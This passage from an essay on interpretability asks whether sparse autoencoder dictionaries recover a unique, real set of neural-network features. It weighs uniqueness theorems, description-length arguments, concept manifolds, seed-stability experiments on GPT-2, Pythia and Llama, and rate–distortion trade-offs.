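Theorem 2 doesn't cover birds and animals, because a bird feature never occurs without the animal feature. Theorem 3 extends the recovery principle to families of one parent feature and two child features, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is, and each child is active often enough. A dictionary recovers all three features if the family is common enough compared with the families outside the m/3 most common.

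This lets realists explain feature splitting. If a dictionary has room for only two features about pets, the best choices are "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", and no feature is active for every pet. With room for a third, it can have separate features for "pet", "cat" and "dog". The general feature that disappeared when the dictionary grew should therefore return when it grows further. On this account, splitting is a temporary result of having too few features, or too low a cap, and does not show that the network lacks a definite set of features.

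However, Theorem 3 only says when each learned feature is active. It doesn't determine the features' directions. For any λ of zero or more, one can write

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁),

where feature 1 is the parent and feature 2 is the child. Suppose that "animal" and "bird" both have strength 1 and that λ is 0.5. The right-hand side then has an animal feature of strength 1.5 and a feature of strength 1 for "bird minus half of animal". The activation is the same, and so are the inputs on which each feature is active.

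This freedom arises in the proof because the combinations that contain "bird" always contain "animal" too. Their intersection is therefore a plane, and the bird direction could point almost anywhere in it. The combinations that contain "animal" have only "animal" in common, so their intersection is a line.

Peng and colleagues regard the alternatives as equivalent because each feature is active on the same inputs, but for some purposes they differ. A researcher who strengthened the bird feature would add only "bird" with one dictionary, but would also remove some of "animal" with the other. Description length might favor one version, since the features' strengths could take fewer bits to encode in it, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the shorter version has the network's own directions.

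### How far the assumptions hold

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 postulates atomic features rather than proving that they exist. If a network's activations are exact sparse sums of such features, and the theorem's conditions hold, then no other dictionary is as efficient by their measure. They concede that a reader might take so strong a conclusion as evidence against the postulate. If someone found two different exact dictionaries with the same size and cap, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

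Nobody has found even one exact dictionary for a language model. The GPT-2 dictionary of 25,000 features left 7% of the variance unexplained. A realist can attribute this to rare features that a larger dictionary would include, and Theorem 2 allows for errors of that kind. But if part of each activation isn't a sparse sum, the theorem doesn't apply.

Garfinkle and Hillar's results do allow for other kinds of error, as long as they are small. In their example of a larger error, two perpendicular features have strength 1 and are never active together. A single feature halfway between them reproduces either one with an error of about 0.71. If the tolerance is that large, a dictionary with the merged feature is as acceptable as the correct one.

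The richness condition is also very demanding. It requires every set of K features to occur together at many different strengths, including sets that no ordinary text would combine. No finite collection of texts can satisfy it, because a finite number of points fits on a finite number of lines. A large enough finite number of points could suffice for the proof, but for realistic dictionaries this number is again astronomical. Without the condition, Theorem 1 could not rule out a dictionary with one entry for every possible text and a cap of one active feature.

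On-or-off features also violate the condition, even if every combination of them occurs. In the A-and-B example, the only nonzero points are A alone, B alone and both together, which lie on three lines. The dictionary with a separate feature for "both" therefore has a cap of one, while the supposedly atomic dictionary has a cap of two. This is why the combined feature could give the shorter description when A and B often occurred together. If their strengths varied separately, the points would fill a plane and the condition would hold.

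The distinguishability condition also excludes the combined feature in a larger dictionary that allows two or more active features at once, because the directions for A, B and "both" lie in one plane. Such a dictionary isn't a rival under the theory, even if its description is shorter.

Another objection is that some patterns are curved. The days of the year, for example, often form a circle in activation space. Peng and colleagues reply that a group of atomic features can produce a curve if their strengths rise and fall in the right order. They picked twelve month-related features from one of their largest dictionaries and found that their strengths alone recovered the curved arrangement of the 366 dates. This shows that the postulate is compatible with curves, but it doesn't show that twelve straight directions are the shortest way to describe one.

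## The case that many dictionaries are equally good

The theorems about atomic features compare only dictionaries that rebuild activations by adding up directions, and they measure efficiency by the number of active features. A critic of realism can question both restrictions. If we count bits instead, or allow other ways of rebuilding an activation, we can fairly easily construct rivals that do as well as any supposedly true dictionary.

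### Relabelled features

Suppose a reversible rule connects two sets of features, so that anyone who knows the strengths in one set can work out the strengths in the other. The rule relabels the possible cases without changing their probabilities. Entropy depends only on those probabilities, so both sets have the same joint entropy, meaning the entropy of all the features together.

The two dictionaries in the A-and-B example are related in this way, so both take 0.680 bits per input under a joint code when A and B coincide on 8% of inputs. An odder dictionary that keeps A but replaces B with "exactly one of A and B" takes the same number of bits, because those two features still determine whether B is present.

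| Features | Joint code (bits) | Separate codes (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A; B | 0.680 | 0.938 |
| A alone; B alone; both | 0.680 | 0.685 |
| A; exactly one of A and B | 0.680 | 0.711 |

Only separate coding distinguishes the dictionaries. It adds about 0.26 bits for A and B, but less than 0.01 for the three features that never occur together.

The best reply is that an explanation should both compress and have the independent additivity that Ayonrinde and colleagues require, so that people can understand each feature alone. The feature "exactly one of A and B" fails this test. Switching it on adds B if A is absent and removes B if A is present, so nobody can say what the feature does without knowing about A.

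This seems a good reason to code features separately, but the features that are easiest to change separately don't always give the shortest code. At 8% co-occurrence, the code is shorter with the three-feature dictionary than with A and B. If a researcher switches on "A alone" while "both" is active, the result contains twice the usual amount of A, which never happens in the data. A realist would also need evidence that the network's later layers respond to features one at a time, and the entropies don't provide it.

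### The choice of language

The shortest program that produces some data depends on the programming language, so a critic can object that description length partly reflects the choice of language. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard answer, a theorem that switching languages changes the length by at most a constant. The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs written in the other.

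Suñé and Martínez think this is enough to make Kolmogorov complexity objective. They also cite the philosopher Stephen Petersen, who considered whether someone could rig a language to make even a large random data set compressible. He concluded that the bias is negligible if the machine that defines the language is small enough.

This is a good answer for large data sets. In the example of two near-duplicate features for Arabic script, the dictionary with the better feature gave a description 50,000 bits shorter over a million tokens. A 10-kilobyte interpreter takes 80,000 bits, so changing the description language could reverse the order. Over 8 billion tokens, the same advantage per token would add up to 400 million bits, far more than the length of any ordinary interpreter.

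The constant from the choice of language still matters when the difference in description length between two dictionaries doesn't grow with the data. Two dictionaries might save equally many bits on every token and differ only in the bits needed to state their directions. Suñé and Martínez's test for a dispensable pattern has this problem because it compares the complexities of two patterns, and neither depends on the number of tokens. The choice of language could therefore determine which of two equally informative features is dispensable.

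The theorem also doesn't limit how much the restricted codes that researchers use in practice can differ. A joint code and separate codes for A and B differ by 0.26 bits per input, which would come to about 2 billion bits over 8 billion inputs, so the choice between them matters much more than the choice between Python and JavaScript.

### An evenly filled plane

Sometimes even separate coding can't choose between dictionaries. Suppose that part of each activation lies in a plane, and that these parts scatter around the origin in a bell-shaped cloud of equal width in every direction. Describe each point by two coordinates, x and y, and then rotate the axes by an angle θ:

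x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

The rotation leaves x² + y² unchanged, and the probability of a point in this cloud depends only on that sum. The new coordinates therefore have the same distribution as the old ones and are still independent of each other. If the standard deviation is 1 and we record each coordinate to the nearest 0.01, encoding a point takes about 17.4 bits at every angle.

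Sparse data behave differently. Suppose that exactly one of two features is active at each point, equally often, with the same spread of strengths. The points then lie on two lines. Coding the coordinates separately takes about 10.7 bits per point if the axes follow the lines, and 16.4 bits if we turn the axes by 45 degrees. (I allow negative strengths here for simplicity. An SAE doesn't, so it would need at least three directions to cover a plane, but it could rotate all three together.)

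The uniqueness theorems don't determine the axes of the even plane. If its two coordinates always occur together, intersecting the combinations that contain them recovers the plane but neither axis.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that something like this happens in language models. They think many concepts lie on manifolds, meaning curved shapes with few dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found such shapes for days of the week, colours and temperatures. When they moved activations along a shape, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

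An SAE can represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of directions that together span it, or tile it with features that each cover one stretch. For example, twelve evenly spaced directions can tile a circle of radius 1. With one direction active at a time, the largest reconstruction error is about 0.26, and turning all twelve by the same angle doesn't change that error. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that separate training runs may produce different groups or tilings that are equally valid.

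Their own results make me a little cautious about "equally valid". None of the five kinds of SAE they trained on Llama's activations represented the manifolds compactly. Reconstructing a manifold took many more features than it had dimensions, and many of those features overlapped. Two such dictionaries might differ only because both are inefficient, and one might be worse than the other. Points are also seldom spread perfectly evenly along a real manifold. The days of the week form seven clusters, so seven directions aimed at the clusters describe the days better than seven aimed between the clusters.

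A realist can reply that the plane is the real pattern. In 512 dimensions, specifying a plane takes 1,020 numbers, and specifying two perpendicular axes in it takes 1,021. The extra number is the angle θ, which does not shorten the description of the data. So if a pattern must be indispensable to count as real, only the plane qualifies, not the angle. Bhalla and colleagues similarly want researchers to treat geometric objects as the basic units. They look for these objects by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions worked poorly.

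Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that features that don't reappear when someone retrains a dictionary still span much the same subspace of activation space. In GPT-2, though, the effective dimension of that subspace is about 60% of the whole layer's, far more than the two dimensions of a plane.

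They also made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but were much less successful with individual features in the plane, even though the researchers had built those features into the data. A closer analysis of inputs where only one unstable feature was active recovered some of them. So when SAEs disagree about the axes, the axes may still exist and the method may be unable to find them.

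### Every pattern and its remainder

McAllister would deny even the plane a special status. He defines a pattern as a string as long as the data, and noise as whatever remains after subtracting it. Any string of the right length then counts as a pattern, and each leaves its own remainder:

E = A + R_A = B + R_B = …

He points out that scientists often divide one data set in several ways. Sea level is about 20 kilometres further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. They attribute a difference of about 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka to uneven gravity, and smaller regional differences to tides, winds and currents. Any dictionary, even one with random directions, similarly divides activations into a reconstruction and an error.

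McAllister argues that neither prediction nor compression can separate real patterns from the rest. A pattern that predicts new data badly is still present in that data, but with more noise, and any limit on the noise would be a human convention. How well a pattern compresses data depends on the noise that accompanies it, so changing the surrounding causes could produce new data that a bogus pattern compresses better than a genuine one. He thinks that since the world causes the whole data set, it must also cause every component, and he concludes that all patterns are real.

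Suñé and Martínez require a pattern to carry information about the data, which is a fairly direct reply. A random string unrelated to the data carries none, because knowing it doesn't make the data any easier to describe. Zero information is a natural limit, unlike a noise level of 10%. Their definition also allows many real patterns in one data set, which answers McAllister's complaint that Ladyman and Ross's allows only one. In a footnote, they add that McAllister's earlier claim that empirical data are incompressible is hard to reconcile with the routine compression of photographs and sound recordings.

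The example of Q is also weaker than it looks. For Q to compress the new data well, the new causes must have produced something that resembles Q, so Q is not bogus in those data. Also, the cause of a total does not have to cause every term in an arbitrary sum that equals it. For example, a temperature of 10 degrees equals 1,000 minus 990, but nothing in the weather corresponds to the 1,000.

McAllister argues more convincingly that one researcher's noise can be another's signal. Astronomers studying stars used to disregard the marks that atmospheric ozone left in their spectra, until R. Elizabeth Griffin used them to study how ozone levels had changed over the twentieth century. An SAE's reconstruction error could likewise contain features that another dictionary would find. This is a reason to expect many real patterns, but not to accept every string as one. McAllister doubts that a few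 structures underlie all the patterns, but he leaves the possibility open.

### Observers with limited time

Kolmogorov complexity assumes an observer who can run a program for as long as it takes. Finzi and colleagues set a time limit T instead. Among the programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within the limit, they choose the one with the smallest value of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

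The first term, called epiplexity, is the program's length and measures how much structure the observer can extract. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode what still looks random to that observer. A longer time limit never increases the total, but it can change how the total divides into structure and noise.

Cryptography provides an extreme case. A strong pseudorandom generator expands a short secret seed into a long string. An observer with unlimited time could find the seed and use it to describe the string, but under standard but unproved assumptions, an observer with a realistic time limit sees almost pure noise. Gliders in the Game of Life are a milder case. An observer without time to simulate the grid does better by learning how gliders behave, although describing that behavior takes a longer program than Conway's rule.

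An observer without enough computing power to run a neural network may need features instead, and the best dictionary depends on how much computation the observer can do. For a layer of 512 neurons, an encoder with 131,072 features takes about 67 million multiplications per token, while one with 4,096 takes about 2 million. An observer who can run only the smaller dictionary can't use the larger one, however few bits it takes. Dennett's Jones, who was content with a cruder pattern that took less work, could have defended his choice this way.

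Time limits also rule out some relabellings. If time is unlimited, a reversible rule and its inverse are about equally complex. With a limit, the rule may be quick to apply but too slow to reverse, as in encryption. Encrypted features have the same joint entropy as the originals, but the observer can't use them. The relabellings of A and B are quick in both directions, so a time limit doesn't rule them out.

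This kind of information depends on the observer's time limit and language, but anyone who adopts the same ones gets the same answer. A realist might propose using the network's own limit and counting a feature only if the next layer can use it. Finzi and colleagues allow other restrictions on P in place of a time limit, but they don't apply their measure, epiplexity, to features. Epiplexity also measures the amount of structure without identifying its parts, so two dictionaries whose axes are rotated relative to each other could have the same epiplexity.

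### Colours and shapes

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) questions whether there is a complete list of features to find. Smith accepts a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, and thinks the evidence for it is good. He doubts the strong hypothesis, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. He also doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. For example, it isn't obvious whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of "greyhound" and the other breeds.

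In one of Smith's examples, a network represents coloured shapes using three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could have six directions, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination. Smith takes the use of nine as a sign that the dictionary has become too large. Counting bits doesn't reliably support that conclusion, for example when every input shows one coloured shape and all nine combinations are equally common.

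| Dictionary | Separate codes (bits) | Joint code (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Six directions | 5.51 | 3.17 |
| Nine directions | 4.53 | 3.17 |

Separate coding favours the nine memorised combinations because it doesn't take into account that an object has only one colour and one shape. In a layer of 512 neurons, the three extra directions take about 24,600 bits to state, but shorter descriptions of the inputs make up for this after about 25,000 inputs. With a joint code, both dictionaries need the same number of bits for each input, so the six directions give a total description about 24,600 bits shorter. Whether MDL prevents or encourages memorisation here therefore depends on the code.

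Smith also objects that a network may represent something without having a feature for it. He uses Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as if it followed a rule that it doesn't store anywhere. AlphaZero, a chess program, may choose a move based on a long search through possible continuations, and no single part of the program has to contain the reasons. If language models also work like this, even a uniquely best dictionary could leave out much of what they represent. That would limit how much features can explain, but the features that exist would still be real.

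### No features, several sets or a common core

Features can be real even if several dictionaries are equally good, because two equally good descriptions can both be much shorter than the bit map. To argue that no features are real, a critic would have to show that no dictionary saves bits once the directions and errors are included, or that none predicts anything new. In the rough estimate for GPT-2, the saving almost disappeared once the errors were included, which is more worrying for a realist than equally good dictionaries are.

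One could instead conclude that several overlapping sets of features are real. This seems right when the sets describe things at different levels of detail, as "dog" and "greyhound" do. If so, a layer would have no single number of features, because the count would depend on the level of detail.

A more cautious realist could hold that only what equally good dictionaries share is real. What they share depends on which translations between them we allow. Rotations within a plane preserve the plane, so this view works well if we allow only those. But if we allow every reversible rule, the dictionaries share only which inputs their features distinguish and how often each case occurs, which includes no directions. The realist therefore has to say which translations count, perhaps only those that the network's next layer could carry out, and code lengths alone can't justify that choice.

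## What retraining the dictionary shows

Researchers can partly test whether equally good dictionaries have anything in common by training several on the same activations and comparing their features. Training starts from random weights, which a computer generates from a number called the seed, so a new seed changes only the starting point. If the activations determine the features and training works well, every seed should lead to much the same dictionary.

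### Two seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers measured the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An algorithm then paired the features of the two SAEs one-to-one to make the average cosine as high as possible.

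The features of the two dictionaries were paired twice, once by the directions the decoder uses to rebuild activations and once by those the encoder uses to detect features. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features passed. In a dictionary of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% passed.

With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell as seeds were added, and a curve that levelled off above zero fit the decline better than one that fell to zero. Each new run may therefore keep producing some features of its own, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from. Overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. TopK SAEs overlapped less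 than SAEs that penalise total activation strength. Earlier researchers had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2 with SAEs of the second type, but their dictionaries were smaller.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a list of the features the model truly uses. They attribute the disagreement to local optima, solutions that no small change to the weights would improve, even if a very different solution would be better.

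### What a cosine of 0.7 allows

Several other teams also use 0.7 as their main threshold. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two random directions almost never have a cosine that high, so matches are not accidents. But the threshold still allows loose matches. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, and a match at that angle, even when scaled to fit the feature as closely as possible, would recover only 49% of the feature's squared length.

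A direction halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so an equal mixture of "cat" and "dog" could pass as a match for "cat". Paulo and Belrose found an average cosine of 0.72 among features whose two pairings agreed on a partner, and 0.33 among the rest. Their threshold is close to the first group's average, so a modest change to it could move the headline figure considerably.

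### Ninety-six seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

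They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In their tables for this layer and dictionary size, the stable share is 45% in one place and 52% in another, and the unstable share is 8% or 10%. With either set of figures, more than a third of the features fall in between, so the two labels don't divide the features cleanly.

They tested how much each group matters by deleting random sets of features and putting the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so they deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the unstable features still hardly affected the reconstruction and made next-token prediction only modestly worse, while deleting the stable ones did much more damage. The experiment shows what features contribute,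 but not whether they are indispensable, because the remaining features could not readjust individually.

The unstable features span much the same subspace from run to run, so they are not just random. A simple classifier trained to identify the unstable directions in one SAE worked about equally well on the others.

Gerasimov and colleagues show how this can happen using artificial data in which 20 of 100 known features lie in a single plane. With eight features active at a time, each feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although different runs put these features in similar subspaces. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so these data violate the spark condition that the uniqueness theorems require. The researchers caution that this mechanism need not explain every unstable feature in GPT-2.

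They also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable features disappeared across a wide range of thresholds. The training method was the same in both cases, so it can't alone explain the agreement between runs on the real GPT-2.

### From small dictionaries to large ones

Researchers can also keep the activations fixed and change the dictionary's size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on a layer of GPT-2. They wanted to know whether a larger dictionary contains new information or only describes the old information in more detail.

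Their method, called stitching, takes a feature from a larger SAE and adds it to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the smaller SAE lacked some of the information the feature carries. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice, so the researchers replace the old features it resembles with the new one. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by their cosine similarity to those in the smaller SAE and treated any below 0.7 as new. For another model, Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was 0.4. By adding new features and swapping similar ones, they moved in steps from 768 features to 12,288, and the error fell on average at every stage.

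Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match in the smaller SAE has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Where this feature is active, the smaller SAE's squared error is 0.59 above its usual level, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. So small dictionaries are incomplete, as a realist would expect if they have room only for the most common features.

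The other half of the work is more awkward for realists. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. The meta-SAE split the direction for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. These components closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Given only descriptions of the components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time.

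The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the components leave out a good deal of each feature. A composite feature can also still be useful for compression. With 7 bits for each strength, sending one active feature from the large dictionary takes 22.6 bits, while sending six components takes 109. If the components would not otherwise have been active, a separate direction for Einstein saves more bits than it takes to store after about 140 occurrences, even without counting the more accurate reconstruction. By the standard of compression, "Einstein" can therefore be a real pattern alongside "scientist" and "Germany".

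### Parent features that return

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues got a result more favourable to the realist. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and trained SAEs on about 90 million texts. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. The smaller dictionaries could use 32 features per text, and the largest could use 128.

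For Gemini's embedding model, 72.6% of the directions in the dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. For the other model, Nemotron, the figure was 69.4%. Matching features by when and how strongly they were active, instead of by direction, gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. In all but the smallest dictionaries, the more common features were clearly more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts.

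They also tested the prediction that a parent feature should return after feature splitting has removed it. One of their examples is a feature for words that start with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words that activate the best candidate for this feature.

| Dictionary size | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
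| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dictionary of 2,048 has separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each includes some of the general "a" direction. The largest dictionary has both the specific features and the general one. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use 128 active features, the general feature no longer disappeared at middle sizes, so its disappearance seems to come mainly from allowing too few active features.

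With 128 active features, however, the share of persistent directions in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary fell from 72.6% to 58.7%. The threshold also misses some of the splitting. At 2,048 features, the "ab" direction is roughly 0.85 of the pure "ab" direction in the largest dictionary plus 0.36 of the general "a" direction. Its cosine with the pure direction is about 0.85, so the two count as the same feature even though the one in the smaller dictionary includes part of the general "a" direction.

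Leask and colleagues rebuilt the directions of a large dictionary from components like those in a small one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, writing the directions of small dictionaries as mixtures of those in the largest. Both reconstructions work reasonably well, and neither shows by itself which dictionary holds the basic units.

The number of active features may explain the difference. The SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained had 35 to 44 active features per token at every dictionary size, which in a large dictionary favors merging things that occur together. In the Gemini dictionaries, the median cosine between the directions for word beginnings was 0.144 at 32,768 features, but only 0.008 at 131,072, where twice as many features could be active. A meta-SAE extracts components that several directions share, so it would find little in directions this close to perpendicular. Training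 a meta-SAE on the largest Gemini dictionary would be a good test of this explanation.

### Why the headline figures differ

The lowest agreement comes from physics-informed networks, which learn to solve equations such as the one for heat flow. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained dictionaries of 512 features on 128-neuron layers of these networks, with three seeds for each network. After one-to-one matching, the mean cosine was about 0.35, and only 1% to 2% of features exceeded 0.7. Two sets of 512 random directions in that space, matched the same way, would have a mean of about 0.25.

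Patil and colleagues call these dictionaries "equally valid", but the check they offer compares separately trained networks, not separate dictionaries for the same network. Their SAEs also used an average of between 77 and 141 features at once. The uniqueness theorems apply in 128 dimensions only when at most 64 features are active at once, so they give no reason to expect these dictionaries to agree.

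| Activations from | Features | Compared with | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed networks | 512 | Another seed | 1–2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Another seed | 30% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Another seed | 42% |
| Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | Another seed | 54.5% |
| GPT-2 | 1,536 | A dictionary of 768 | 57% |
| Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | All five larger dictionaries | 72.6% |
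| GPT-2 | 16,384 | Another seed | 75% |
| Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | Another seed | 87% |

The figures differ partly because the matching rules differ. Those for Llama and Pythia count a match only when the encoder and decoder give the same partner, while the others use the decoder alone. The figures also depend on how many runs a feature must reappear in. For GPT-2, the average chance that a feature reappears in one other run is 75%, but only about half of the features reappear in nearly all runs.

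In the Gemini dictionaries, agreement between seeds falls from 87% to 54.5% as the dictionary grows from 4,096 features to 32,768, but the effect of size varies. In the GPT-2 layer that Gerasimov and colleagues studied most closely, the stable share stayed between 43% and 45% as they quadrupled the dictionary. In one layer of Pythia, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% over the same range.

Much of the apparent turnover between large dictionaries of different sizes may come from the seed rather than from size. In the Gemini dictionary of 32,768 directions, 48.5% have a match in both larger dictionaries, which is not much below the 54.5% that match when only the seed changes.

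The type of SAE affects stability about as much as any other factor. On GPT-2, with roughly the same number of active features, 81% of features were stable in an SAE that penalises the total strength of active features, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE. But the TopK SAE explained more of the variance in the activations, 89% compared with 83%.

### Failed searches and genuine ties

Two runs can produce different dictionaries because at least one of them stopped at a poor solution. That kind of disagreement isn't evidence against a single best dictionary. Two runs can also disagree because several dictionaries are equally good. Retraining alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct, and there is some evidence for each.

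Longer training makes runs agree more, which suggests that many disagreements arise because training stopped too early. But when Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%. This could mean that the remaining disagreements are between equally good alternatives, or that training gets stuck in the same kind of suboptimal solution however long it lasts.

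Gerasimov and colleagues come closest to demonstrating a tie between dictionaries. They pooled the distinct features from many runs, selected the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, with far fewer unstable features. So at least two quite different dictionaries of the same size and sparsity have nearly the same error. Some of the selected features drifted towards less common directions during this training, which suggests that unstable directions can be useful too.

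Agreement is also ambiguous, because runs that share a method share its biases. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, began from the same seed. That shared seed probably explains part of an earlier finding that features match well between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Agreement also depends on the type of SAE, since the same activations yield much more consistent features under one penalty than under another. The comparison with a random network shows that the method doesn't explain all of the agreement, but not how much it does explain. A harder test is whether features recur when the training text changes as well.

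### Nobody counted the bits

These experiments compared the rival dictionaries' directions, activity and reconstruction error, but not the number of bits each dictionary uses, so they didn't test whether the shortest description is unique. The published figures do allow rough estimates of the bit counts, using the earlier bound for GPT-2 (7 bits per strength, plus the bits to identify each active feature) and the rule that halving the typical error saves one bit per number.

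For the eight dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained, going from 768 features to 49,152 adds about 374 bits per token for the features and saves about 449 on corrections, a net saving of 75 bits. Doubling the size again adds 78 bits and saves only 33. The description is therefore shortest at 49,152 features, but not by much, and nearly half of the final increase comes from the largest dictionary happening to use slightly more active features per token. Specifying the feature directions adds only 2 to 4 bits per token when spread over the 300 million training tokens, so including it doesn't change how the dictionaries rank.

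The same estimate suggests that the most reproducible dictionary need not compress best. The GPT-2 SAE with 81% stable features takes about 200 more bits per token than the TopK SAE with 52%, because its larger errors need longer corrections. Ranking the two SAEs by how often their features recur would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by compression.

Under this formula, two TopK dictionaries of the same size take the same number of bits for their features, so any difference in description length must come from the errors. If one run explains 89.2% of the variance and another explains 89.3%, the second takes about 5 fewer bits per token, or 5 billion fewer over a billion tokens. Dictionaries whose explained variance matches to three decimal places may therefore still differ greatly in description length, and an exact tie between separate runs would be surprising.

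But the best of 96 runs is only the best dictionary found so far, and a 97th run might produce a better one with different features. Ranking the runs by total description length would be more informative, because it would show whether the dictionaries that give shorter descriptions resemble one another more than the others do. If they do, the disagreement is mostly a failure of training, and better training should reduce it. If the dictionaries with the shortest descriptions differ as much as the rest, the case for a single best dictionary is much weaker.

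## How much reconstruction error to tolerate

Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed have nearly the same reconstruction error, so their description lengths are fairly easy to compare. Dictionaries trained at different sparsities can have very different errors, so which one gives the shorter description can depend on how much error the sender may leave uncorrected.

### The trade-off curve

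Researchers usually compare SAE designs by training each one at several values of L0 and plotting reconstruction error against L0. The error falls as L0 rises, because a sum of more features can match an activation more closely. A design with a lower curve does better on this test. The lowest points anyone has reached form the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, along which reducing the error always requires more active features.

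Rate–distortion theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1959, describes this kind of trade-off in bits. The rate–distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits per data point that keeps the average error at or below D. The survey *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) restates the central theorem that codes can come arbitrarily close to this limit by encoding long enough blocks of data together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) applies the theory to SAEs, with squared error as the distortion and L0 as the rate, although L0 is only a proxy for bits.

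For bell-shaped (Gaussian) data with variance σ², the function is

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits per number.

Halving the permitted squared error therefore always takes another half bit per number, or 384 more bits for an activation of 768 numbers. The formula gives the number of bits each tolerance requires, but no reason to prefer one tolerance to another.

MDL doesn't justify a particular tolerance either, since the procedure Ayonrinde and colleagues propose starts from one that someone has already chosen. All the SAEs in their MNIST experiment had about the same error, so the experiment doesn't show whether pen strokes would still give the shortest description at half or twice that error.

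### Two dictionaries

One hypothetical dictionary for a layer of 768 neurons, A, takes 380 bits per token and leaves 20% of the variance unexplained. Another, B, takes 1,380 bits and leaves 2%. The sender has to add corrections if a dictionary's error exceeds the tolerance. If the errors are Gaussian and spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, each halving of the squared error takes 384 more bits per token.

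At a tolerance of 10%, the sender has to halve A's error, which brings A's total to 764 bits. B needs no corrections and stays at 1,380, so A is shorter. At a tolerance of 1%, the sender has to reduce A's error twentyfold, which takes about 1,660 bits and brings the total to 2,040. B's error only has to be halved, for a total of 1,764, so B is shorter. The table also includes a description that uses no features and treats the whole activation as Gaussian noise.

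| Tolerance | No features (bits) | Dictionary A (bits) | Dictionary B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 892 | 380 | 1,380 |
| 10% | 1,276 | 764 | 1,380 |
| 5% | 1,660 | 1,148 | 1,380 |
| 2% | 2,167 | 1,656 | 1,380 |
| 1% | 2,551 | 2,040 | 1,764 |

A takes fewer bits than B only at tolerances above about 3.3%. The figures slightly overstate the bits B needs at loose tolerances, because a sender could round B's feature strengths more coarsely or leave out its weakest features. These savings would have to cut B's bits by about 45% for B to match A at a tolerance of 10%.

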